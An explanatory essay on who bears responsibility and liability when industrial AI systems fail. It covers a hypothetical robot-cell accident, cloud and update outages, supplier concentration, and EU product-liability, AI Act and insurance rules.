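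The agencies ask for a person in the loop, which is somewhat at odds with their warning that problems can escalate before anyone notices. They propose adding safety limits and independent sensors that prompt someone to intervene. This works for maintenance advice or a slowly filling tank. If harm can follow within a second, the safeguard has to act automatically, and people should decide beforehand when it will.

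### Half a second at the biscuit plant

If the arm was half a metre from the crouching worker and moving towards her at 1 metre per second, it would have hit her in half a second. At that speed it takes 0.4 seconds and 20 centimetres to stop, so the operator would have had to press the button within 0.3 seconds. People often need a second or more to respond to something unexpected. He also had three cells to watch, so even a perfectly attentive operator who divided his time equally would have been looking at another cell two-thirds of the time.

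He had no cue to look until he heard her shout. He had a working button and permission to press it, but not the time or information he needed to use it. Human oversight could not have protected against this kind of accident, however conscientious the operator.

A good way to judge the operator is to imagine the plant's best operator in his place. That person would have seen the same panel and pressed the same button too late. If the plant's report says that "the operator failed to react in time", it will be accurate but misleading, because it implies that he was at fault.

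The operator did have an earlier chance to act, because he knew that a colleague had complained about the arm two weeks before. How much he should be blamed for doing nothing depends on what the plant allowed him to do. If any operator could lock a cell at slow speed until someone had investigated a complaint, he neglected a duty. If only a manager could do that, he could still have pressed the matter, but his supervisor could already read the complaint in the log.

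## Suppliers of computing, networks and base models

At the biscuit plant, the operator was nearest the arm, and the cloud company, the maker of the edge computer and the base-model supplier were furthest away. Their products all worked on the night of the accident, but any of them could fail in future, and then it would matter what these companies owe to a plant they have never seen.

The effects of such a failure depend largely on where the AI model runs. In the robot cell it runs on the edge computer, while the cloud only stores it and delivers new versions, so the cell could operate for weeks without the internet. Other systems send their data to a model in the cloud and wait for a result. The wait is harmless for a forecast of bearing wear but would be dangerous in the robot cell. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second, every tenth of a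 second of network delay adds 26 centimetres to the distance at which the system must detect that person.

The base model's contribution is harder to see. The model provides much of what the system can recognise before the provider adds its own images, but it can also pass on weaknesses, such as doing worse on dark images.

### A lost connection

The same cloud outage can have different effects depending on how the integrator programmed the robot's controller. Suppose the provider moves the camera model into the cloud to save the cost of edge computers. The cloud service then fails, and the controller stops receiving outputs. If the integrator programmed the controller to keep the last output until a new one arrives, and that output was "no person", the arm runs at full speed until the outage ends. If the controller treats a missing output as "person near", the arm slows down and the line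 packs fewer biscuits.

On 13 November 2026, a dosing fault at a theme park hotel in Brühl, Germany, put too much chlorine into a pool. Fifteen guests were injured, and four went to hospital. A lost message may have contributed to the injuries. The hotel's operator said a warning email failed to arrive during a disruption to Microsoft's services, according to EconoTimes' *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft’s Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*, describes the injuries as a direct result of the outage but notes that no Microsoft service controlled the dosing.

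The word "direct" is too strong, because the dosing system had already failed. The company that gave the account of the email also had a reason to blame somebody else. Even if its account is accurate, email is a poor way to send a chlorine alarm. A siren beside the pool, or a sensor that cuts off the pump, would have worked without Microsoft.

### A faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed, and Tesla halted some production lines in Texas and Nevada. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 97% were running again after six days.

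The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that. That would leave customers with at least $4.3 billion in losses unless they could recover money from CrowdStrike, whose contracts limited what it would pay. Tesla did not publish a loss figure for its stopped production lines.

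The biscuit plant's new model arrived much as CrowdStrike's update did, from outside and without anyone at the plant testing it, although the update contained no AI model. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. It later promised to release such updates in stages and to let customers choose when to install them, precautions that were already familiar in 2024.

Releasing updates in stages does not catch every defect. Microsoft first tests changes in laboratories and on small parts of its network, but The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) describes a defect that went unnoticed for about four months. On 11 November, Microsoft's systems rerouted some traffic, and servers behind its email service began to run out of memory. Automatic systems then moved the load to healthy servers, which also failed. Microsoft took about 15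 hours to realise it had a large problem and another 15 to begin installing a fix.

Undoing recent updates did not help because the defect predated them. A plant whose only recovery plan is to restore last week's version could have the same problem. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because the traffic and hardware in its laboratories did not match real conditions. Testing the camera model on the provider's own images had the same weakness.

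This outage seems to have disrupted offices more than production. *Microsoft outage hits global food and drink* (Robinson, 2026) quotes a source at a large British food supplier who guessed during the outage that companies would still fill orders through their own systems but would struggle to communicate about them. That is one person's guess, but it illustrates the value of keeping production separate from office software.

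### A base model that changes

A new version of a base model can cause harm even when nothing breaks down. Suppose the waterworks uses a language model in the cloud to sort maintenance reports. Its software prompts the model for one word, "urgent" or "routine", and files any other output as routine. The model's maker retires the old version, and the new one returns "Urgent: the seal on the chlorine pump is leaking". This output is better, but the software files the report as routine because it accepts only the single word "urgent".

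The new version may also judge urgency differently. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each month and 40 are urgent. The old version flags 38 of the urgent reports and 60 harmless ones. The new version flags 30 urgent reports and 10 harmless ones. Total mistakes fall from 62 to 20, so the maker can truthfully advertise an improvement, but the system now misses 10 urgent reports a month instead of 2.

A provider that keeps its own copy of a base model can go on using the old version. A provider that accesses the model over the internet can use the old version only until the supplier switches it off, so the provider needs enough notice to test the replacement on its own task.

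### The case for the suppliers

These suppliers can reasonably argue that they owe the plant very little. Their products are general, like steel or electricity. They do not know how a particular plant uses those products, and the plant chose to depend on them. The hotel pool fits this argument well, since email is a very general product and Microsoft had no reason to know that one message was about chlorine.

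But some infrastructure is made for factories. Amazon closed Lookout for Vision, a cloud service for finding defects on production lines, on 31 October 2025 after about a year's notice. A year is reasonable for office software but short for a production line that may run for decades. A company that advertises to factories should expect them to depend on its service, and should plan updates and withdrawals accordingly.

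Most of what a plant needs to know from a supplier concerns the supplier's own product, such as how long outages last, what changed in the new version, and which images the model handles badly. A supplier has no good reason to withhold this information, even if it doesn't know the plant. It can be excused for not foreseeing a particular accident there, because a cloud company with millions of customers cannot study all their machines, and many customers would object if it tried.

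Industrial customers can prepare for the loss of a data centre, but they can do little about the causes of most outages. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks.

The suppliers' argument is weakest when they control updates. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, points out that a cloud, model or platform company may shape what a robot can do, while the effects on safety appear at the site where it works. Liu recommends assigning responsibility to whoever has control. The paper is mostly about employment and offers no evidence from accidents, but the recommendation makes sense for updates. A supplier that can change the software in a running plant without the operator's permission is helping to run the plant. It should at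 least give the operator advance notice and the option to postpone the change.

The biscuit plant chose the camera system, but the provider chose the base model and the cloud. The plant may never have heard of the companies that supply them. So the argument that customers chose to depend on a supplier applies mainly to the provider, and it assumes that the provider had other suppliers to choose from.

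### How concentrated the supply is

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract relationships between organisations, such as supply, investment and partnership, from more than 13,000 public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026. They then measured how unevenly these relationships were distributed among companies.

| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Relationships held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equally connected companies |
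|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |

The 80% figure is less striking than it sounds, because a tenth of 3,677 companies is still about 368. The last column is more informative. In computing and hardware, supply relationships among the 740 companies are as concentrated as they would be in a market of 18 equally connected companies. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Anthropic have the most supply relationships. Apart from a dip in 2023, concentration has tended to rise even as more companies have joined.

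The researchers started the map from 36 makers of large models, so companies close to those are bound to look central, and the makers of factory networks and edge computers probably get thin coverage. They counted relationships, not sales, although they expect sales would show even more concentration. The data are good evidence that a few companies are central to AI in general, but weaker evidence about what a biscuit plant can buy.

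Concentration among cloud suppliers can make a plant's backup systems less effective. Suppose a plant buys a second camera system from another provider as a backup, and each system depends on a cloud service that is down for 10 hours a year. If the outages are independent, both systems should be down together for 10 × 10 ÷ 8,760 hours, or about 41 seconds a year. If both providers rent from the same cloud company, the systems could be down together for the full 10 hours. The plant can't tell whether its two systems share a cloud company unless the providers name their suppliers.

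It is reasonable to expect more of a large supplier than of a small one with many competitors, because a large supplier can protect thousands of plants with one repair, at little cost for each, and a small customer can neither negotiate with it nor easily leave. A supplier does nothing wrong by being large, though, and depending on one may be safer for a manufacturer than running its own systems. In August 2023 Toyota stopped all 14 of its assembly plants in Japan for about a day because servers in its own parts-ordering system had run out of disk space.

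### Shared responsibility models

Cloud companies publish shared responsibility models, which divide the work between themselves and their customers. Amazon Web Services handles "security *of* the cloud", which covers buildings, hardware and basic software, while customers handle "security *in* the cloud", which covers their data, their settings and who has access. Customers have less to look after if they buy a more complete service. Amazon divides resilience, the ability to withstand failures, in a similar way. Microsoft has a version for AI that separates the platform, the application and the way people use it.

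These documents are useful because they stop customers from assuming that the cloud company does everything. But they describe only two parties, and the robot cell involves more than two.

| Task | Typical cloud model | Robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the servers running | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Control who can send an update | Customer | Provider |
| Test what the update does | Customer | Provider, then the plant on site |
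| Prepare for a cloud outage | Customer | Provider and integrator |
| Keep the arm safe without the cloud | Not covered | Integrator and plant |

The cloud company's customer is the AI provider, so the plant is not a party to the document that divides responsibility between the two companies. The cloud company drafts this document, and most customers must accept it as written. It is a fair description of who has access to what, but it cannot settle who should protect the worker.

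Some suppliers go further and prohibit dangerous uses. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of base models released in 2025, bans activities that risk death or bodily harm. Its examples include "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". A waterworks that connected such a model to its chlorine valve would break the terms, and a provider that used one to control a robot arm near people probably would too.

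A ban on safety-critical use in a base model's licence is a clear warning to anyone who reads it and a good reason to blame a provider that ignores it. But the plant will probably never see the licence, because the provider is the one that accepts it. The ban also gives no error rates and doesn't list the conditions in which the model performs badly. If the supplier's sales staff seek factory customers despite the ban, it should count for little in the supplier's favour.

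### What base-model makers owe under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Their makers must keep technical documentation up to date and inform companies that build on the models about their capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that these duties began on 2 August 2025 and that the Commission could enforce them with fines from a year later. Makers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of the duties.

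The information goes to companies that build AI systems, so a waterworks should receive it only if it builds its own.

A company that adapts a model rarely takes on the duties of the model's maker. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of harm on a very large scale). As a rule of thumb, the change must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Even then, the company's duties cover only its own change.

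If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁴. If the waterworks adapts the model to its own maintenance reports with 10²⁰ calculations, it uses one ten-thousandth of the threshold amount. Very few industrial companies will ever come close to the threshold.

This test applies only to the model. A waterworks that connects an unmodified model to its chlorine valve still takes on a provider's duties for the whole system, while the model's maker has only the duties that apply to the model.

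The base model in the robot cell may fall outside these rules. If it can only recognise things in images, it is probably too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Act's rule on written agreements with component suppliers also does not cover machinery. The supplier disclosed the problem with dark images, though the AI Act may not have required it to.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, so it will apply to the edge computer and the camera system. It puts duties on manufacturers in two main stages:

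- Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. This applies to products already on the market too.
- From 11 December 2027, new products must be secure by design. Manufacturers must assess security risks, check the components they build in and fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

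The five-year minimum support period is short for plant equipment. The Act requires the support period to reflect how long people can expect to use the product, so a manufacturer that sells to factories should usually offer more than five years.

The most useful rule for the biscuit plant requires manufacturers, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from updates that change what a product does. The plant could then install security fixes quickly and hold back a new detection model until somebody had tested it in the cell. The Act generally favours automatic security updates, but its preamble makes an exception for industrial settings where they could interfere with operations.

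The Act deals only with security, and it covers cloud processing only where the manufacturer is responsible for the software and the product needs the processing to perform one of its functions. If the camera provider ran its model in the cloud, the Act would cover its own software there but not the servers it rented. Cloud companies have security duties under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive.

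### Who decides what the robot does when the link drops

Losing the cloud link is not an emergency in the current robot cell, because the edge computer keeps classifying images. If the model ran in the cloud, it would be harder to decide how the arm should respond to a lost link. The cloud company could not make that decision, because it doesn't know what the arm is doing and any instruction would have to travel over the failed link. The response would have to be programmed into the robot's controller beforehand.

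A robot arm that stops as soon as it loses its network link may be left holding a heavy box above someone. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, discusses a related case, in which a robot loses its authorisation to act, and recommends approving and documenting the robot's response in advance, then testing it by withdrawing authorisation at random moments. The same method would work for a lost link. Someone could unplug the network cable while the arm is lifting, turning and setting down a box.

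The integrator should make this decision. It knows how the arm, the gripper and the cameras work together, and under the Machinery Regulation it would usually be the manufacturer of the cell. A sensible choice would be for the arm to slow to its safe speed, set down the box and stay slow until the link returns. The provider has to specify how often the controller should expect an output, so that the controller can detect when one is missing. The cloud company has to tell the provider how often its service fails and for how long.

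Suppose the controller waits 0.3 seconds for a missing output before it slows the arm. If a person and the arm are approaching each other, with the arm moving at 1 metre per second, the gap between them shrinks by another 78 centimetres during the wait. The detection distance therefore has to increase from 1.62 to 2.40 metres. If the cameras cannot detect a person at that distance, the integrator should keep the model on the edge computer.

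The plant should approve the choice before the cell goes into service, because it will have to work with a slow arm during an outage. An outage as long as Microsoft's would last several shifts, and by the second, somebody would want to switch the arm back to full speed. Nobody on shift should be able to do this by making the controller ignore the missing signal. If the plant needs full production during outages, it should have a fence with a gate ready.

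## Who pays for harm: liability, contracts and insurance

A robot arm that slows down when it loses its link reduces the plant's output somewhat, but one that breaks somebody's shoulder can cost a million euros. Each company involved will have a reason why another should pay. Injured workers often get compensation from a company that was less to blame than their employer.

### Fault and strict liability

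Under fault-based liability, an injured person has to show that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. The worker at the biscuit plant might argue that a competent provider would have printed its test figures in the manual. Under strict liability, she only has to show that a product was defective and that the defect injured her. The maker may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

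Strict liability still requires a defect. A saw isn't defective just because it can cut off a finger. Similarly, a camera system that misses one approach in 10,000 may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, particularly if the plant uses it behind a fence. In that case, its maker owes nothing under these rules for harm that results from a miss.

One argument for strict liability is that the maker can often prevent accidents at the lowest cost and can spread the cost of those that still happen over all its customers. Another is that a victim can rarely find out how carefully a distant software company worked. But accident insurance also compensates workers without proof of fault, so the EU's legislators go too far when they call liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly.

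### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but the old rules cover products supplied before that date, so neither law would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

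If the companies supplied everything in the robot cell before that date, the old rules apply to the accident. An update can change this, because a product should count as newly supplied when its maker substantially modifies it through software.

The new directive expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that puts its name on another company's product is also a manufacturer, a rule that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand. A company that makes a product for its own use is a manufacturer too, so a waterworks that built its own chlorine system could be strictly liable if the system poisoned people.

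If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker can be liable too, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either maker. In the robot cell, the integrator would be liable for the whole cell, the provider for the camera system and the base-model supplier for its model. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's maker. The base-model supplier could use this defence, since the provider chose to rely on its model in dark conditions despite the technical documentation.

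Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a provider that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software. Internet access does not count as part of a product, but a product that becomes dangerous when its connection fails may be defective. For example, a robot controller may be defective if it loses its connection and keeps the arm at full speed because the last output it received was "no person".

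### When a camera system is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, its instructions and its foreseeable use, including the effect of other products connected to it. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, they also consider any failure to do so.

These criteria favour the worker. According to the EU directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the warning about poor light would not protect the provider. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration by people who work with machinery, so it should also include crouching to free a jammed box, which is not a lapse.

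The preamble also says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm it causes. This largely settles who would pay for an injury caused by a machine like Matthias's self-adapting lift, though it doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. (The executive who missed his meeting would still get nothing, because he lost only money.)

A maker does not have to pay, however, if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, even if the maker did not have it. A provider whose own tests had shown that its system missed partly hidden people could not use this defence. Countries can abolish the defence in certain circumstances. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de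 Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's survey updated in August 2026, found that nine countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, were keeping it, while Finland's draft law left it out.

### Getting the evidence

The worker still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in two ways.

Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. The court can also presume what she would otherwise have to prove:

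- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Lacking a log that the law requires counts as breaking a safety rule.
- It presumes that a defect caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of the defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, and she shows that what she claims is likely.

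The defendant can try to rebut each presumption. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty and states that the injured person does not have to explain how the AI works.

In the robot cell example, the worker could demand the provider's test results for both versions of the model. It is less clear whether a court could make the provider run the images from that night through the earlier version. The duty to disclose includes compiling documents from evidence the defendant already has, but a new test goes beyond that. The court might have to appoint an expert to run the test.

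A more awkward problem is that the images and the shift log belong to the plant. If she sues only the provider, the plant is not a defendant, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The provider might then have to disclose its files while the plant withholds the best evidence.

### Updates and ageing machines

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to send updates counts as control, so the provider of the camera system can still be held liable for its model as long as it can replace the model overnight. The directive doesn't require manufacturers to provide updates, and it may excuse a manufacturer whose customer failed to install them.

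The integrator has a better argument, because it neither wrote nor sent the new version. It would be responsible for the update only if it had authorised or consented to it, and making a connection technically possible is not consent. But the corner was already uncovered when the integrator handed over the cell, and no later event can excuse that.

Strict liability ends ten years after a product is placed on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. This limit suits phones better than factory equipment, which can run for decades. Suppose a provider sells a camera system in 2027 and keeps updating it until 2040. If the system fails to detect a worker in 2039 and she is injured, she has no claim under the directive unless one of the updates was a substantial modification, which starts a new ten-year period. Otherwise, she would have to prove fault. It is hard to see why a provider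 that still controls the software should no longer be strictly liable for it.

### Only people can claim

For industry, the directive's most important limits are on who can claim and for what. Only individual people can claim compensation, along with anyone who takes over their claims, such as an insurer that has already paid them. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes and purely financial losses.

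If the arm breaks the worker's shoulder and her own watch, she can claim for both. The plant has no such claim for a wrecked €40,000 conveyor or a month's stoppage on the line, so companies have to rely on contracts and the ordinary national law of fault for those losses.

This division is defensible because a company can negotiate a contract, buy insurance and inspect what it buys, while a worker has to accept the machine her employer provides. It works less well for a small plant that has to accept a large vendor's standard terms. But holding software makers strictly liable for every customer's lost production would be extremely expensive, and customers would pay for it through higher prices.

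### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Twelve countries had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

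Germany has since finished too. According to Januschewsky (2026) in the Austrian business blog *Neue Produkthaftung*, the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Five days before the deadline, Austria had only a ministry's draft, and no government bill had reached its parliament.

If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, an injured worker there cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the worker may have a claim against the state for her loss. Both routes are slower than an ordinary suit.

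National laws will also differ, although the directive aims for uniform rules. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording for the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult, which may conflict with the directive. Denmark wants to keep a rule that requires distributors to show they weren't at fault, which could affect an integrator that resells a camera system.

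### Workers' compensation in the United States

American states require most employers to insure their workers against injuries on the job. This insurance, called workers' compensation, pays medical costs and usually about two-thirds of lost wages, regardless of fault. In exchange, the worker generally cannot sue the employer, even for gross carelessness. The main exceptions vary by state and include cases where the employer caused the harm deliberately or failed to buy the insurance.

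The system pays quickly and spares an injured worker a trial against her employer. But it pays nothing for pain and suffering, so a seriously injured worker has good reason to look for someone else to sue. The bar on lawsuits protects only the employer, and in a robot cell the obvious defendants are the robot's maker, the provider and the integrator.

As a result, lawsuits can give a distorted picture of who caused an accident. The plant removed the gate, refused the third camera and switched off the lights, but the worker normally could not sue it for any of this. Although the plant still faces safety fines and may pay more for insurance, a jury will spend most of its time on the other companies' mistakes.

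Several European countries have similar systems. In Germany, public accident insurance pays an injured worker, who can normally sue her employer only for injuring her on purpose. The insurer can then make a claim against the maker. In Ireland, by contrast, a worker can sue a careless employer.

### Three lawsuits over robots

On 25 January 1979, the automated storage system at a Ford plant in Michigan had a fault, and Robert Williams had to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of the rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle killed him, crushing him from behind (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). His family sued the system's manufacturer, Litton Industries, claiming that it had designed the system carelessly and failed to warn of its dangers. A jury awarded them $10 million in 1983. Posch writes that the manufacturer eventually paid his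 estate in a settlement.

Ford ran the plant and organised the work, but Litton was the company his family could sue. Litton still had a responsibility, as the designer, to plan for times when the storage system would fail and somebody would have to climb in.

Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a car-parts plant in Ionia, Michigan, died in July 2015 when a robot crushed her head. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax*, filed in federal court in 2017, her husband sued five companies for negligence and defective design, among other claims. They included the integrator, Prodomax, and the robot makers FANUC and Nachi. According to his complaint, the robot had entered her section of the line from a neighbouring one, although safety doors should have prevented this.

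These are allegations, not findings, but they illustrate the difference between a robot and the cell it works in. A robot with no defects can still kill someone if nothing stops it from reaching the next section. Its maker can say the arm was sound, but the integrator has to explain how the sections were kept apart.

In 2025 Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, sued Tesla and FANUC for $51 million. He claims that in July 2023, while he was helping to take a FANUC robot apart at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, its arm suddenly swung and knocked him unconscious. If Tesla was his employer, he can sue it only under one of the exceptions to workers' compensation, a restriction that doesn't apply to his claim against FANUC. Millions of dollars could therefore depend on who employed him.

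None of these suits depends on a mistake by a trained model, so they are evidence of whom injured workers sue, but not of how a court would decide whether a model that misses one person in 500 is defective.

### How contracts move the loss

Companies can agree among themselves who will bear a loss, and providers usually write the first draft. Four kinds of terms are common.

| Term | What it does | Example in the robot cell |
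|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Limits what one party can recover from the other | The provider pays no more than one year's fees |
| Disclaimer | Excludes a promise or a type of loss | The provider does not promise that the system will detect everyone, and pays nothing for lost production |
| Indemnity | Makes one party cover claims that outsiders bring against the other | If a worker sues the provider, the plant reimburses it |
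| Duty to check | Makes the customer responsible for verifying outputs | The plant must confirm that each output is correct before relying on it |

Amazon Web Services, whose industrial products have included the defect-finding service Lookout for Vision, uses contract terms to shift responsibility to customers and limit its own liability. Its standard terms make customers of its AI services responsible for "all decisions made, advice given, actions taken, and failures to take action" based on their use. The company describes outputs as probabilistic and tells customers to evaluate them for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Its general agreement excludes lost profits and caps most liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

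For a cheap service, such a cap is reasonable. If a plant pays €500 a month to look for scratched boxes, the vendor can't insure a production line worth millions out of that fee. If it had to, it would charge far more or refuse to sell to factories. The plant knows what an hour of lost production costs and is in a better position to insure it.

A contractual duty to check outputs is harder to defend when checking is impossible. A person can look at a box before throwing it away, but nobody can review a "no person" output in the half-second before a robot arm arrives. In the second case, the duty doesn't improve safety and is useful only as an argument in court.

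Courts may not accept the argument. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court found Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 and rejected the defence that users could check the summaries themselves. He also recalls that Air Canada tried to disown a discount its chatbot had promised by calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and failed. These cases concern published information and a consumer's ticket, so they are weak guides to a contract between two industrial companies, but they suggest that judges will be sceptical of a company that sells the convenience of AI and then blames customers for relying on it.

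The law also restricts how far contracts can limit liability. Under the new directive, no contract can reduce what a maker owes an injured person, although companies can agree how to share the cost among themselves. German law does not let a company exclude liability in advance for harm it causes intentionally, and German courts can strike out unfair standard terms even between businesses. American courts generally enforce liability caps between companies unless a term is extremely unfair or the conduct was much worse than ordinary carelessness.

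The directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to seek reimbursement from that company after an accident. Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their drafts. Germany's government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. The agreement doesn't stop the injured person from suing the software company.

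### Can a contract move blame?

A contract can clearly move the cost of an accident. It is harder to say whether it can move moral responsibility.

A provider can, in one sense, pass responsibility to a user by agreement, since people could not divide work if everyone remained equally responsible for everything. If the provider gives the plant the system's error rates and the plant agrees to test the cameras at night, testing becomes the plant's job. If the plant then skips the tests to save an afternoon, it bears most of the blame for any problems they would have revealed.

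But signing a contract does not by itself make the plant responsible, just as control of the sensitivity setting did not. If the provider withholds its test results, a clause that makes the plant "solely responsible for safe use" transfers the cost of harm but not the responsibility for it.

There is good reason to enforce the clause between the two companies if both are professionals and the plant accepted it freely, probably in return for a lower price. But the worker did not sign the contract or share in the discount. The provider owed her a duty not to expose her to a danger it knew about, and the plant could not waive that duty on her behalf.

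If the plant indemnifies the provider, the plant pays for the provider's mistake, but the provider is still to blame for it. Similarly, when an insured driver runs someone over, the insurer pays almost all of the damages, but no one blames the insurer for the driving. The indemnity may also make the mistake more likely, since the provider has less to lose.

### Insurance and AI exclusions

Several insurance policies could cover an accident in a robot cell. Workers' compensation or public accident insurance pays the injured worker. General and product liability policies cover the provider and the integrator when the worker sues them. Professional liability policies cover mistakes in services and software, but often exclude bodily injury. Business interruption insurance covers lost production, though standard policies pay only if something has physically damaged the plant's property. A worker's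 broken shoulder is not property damage, so a plant that had to stop its line after the accident could be uninsured for the lost production.

Insurers have started to exclude AI from some of these policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. These can remove cover for bodily injury and property damage, as well as for claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several types of professional and management liability insurance, which applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.

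An exclusion limited to generative AI should leave the camera system insured, because a model that classifies images as "person" or "no person" is not what people usually mean by generative AI. The same exclusion would apply to a language model that sorts maintenance reports at the waterworks. If an insurer used Berkley's broad wording in a general liability policy, the policy would exclude both systems. A provider whose professional policy also did not cover injuries would then have no cover for the most serious harm its product could do.

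*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the new directive may also expose businesses to new liabilities that their policies don't cover, and urges brokers to review those policies. Brokers profit from selling more insurance, but the warning is plausible because a policy written for makers of physical goods may not mention software.

Insurers are cautious about industrial AI because they set prices from past claims, and few claims have involved it. One faulty update could also injure people or stop production lines at hundreds of plants on the same night, whereas car accidents are mostly independent of one another. Some insurers still see a market. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered cover for AI that performs worse than promised.

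An exclusion also hurts people with claims against the policyholder. If the provider is a young company with €200,000 in assets and no cover, someone who wins a €1 million judgment against it can collect at most €200,000. Plants should therefore ask for a certificate of insurance before they sign and check whether the policy excludes AI.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

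The proposal would have mattered most for claims against users. Suppose an AI system had controlled the chlorine at the hotel in Brühl. The injured guests could sue the system's maker under the Product Liability Directive, but not the hotel, which only used the system. To get compensation from the hotel for carelessness, they would have to rely on ordinary national law, without the help with evidence that the proposal offered.

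On 22 October 2026, Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house and said the law should also cover testing and development. The Commission defended its decision, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

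Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus on AI, argued against a new law. She said the EU already has a complete set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which have not yet taken effect. Her argument does not address compensation, because the Act imposes duties and fines but does not set out who must compensate an injured person.

A better argument against a second liability law is that the Product Liability Directive already makes the manufacturer of a finished product strictly liable if AI in that product injures someone. No court has yet applied the new rules, so legislators do not know what the rules fail to cover. A second law could also give companies overlapping disclosure duties.

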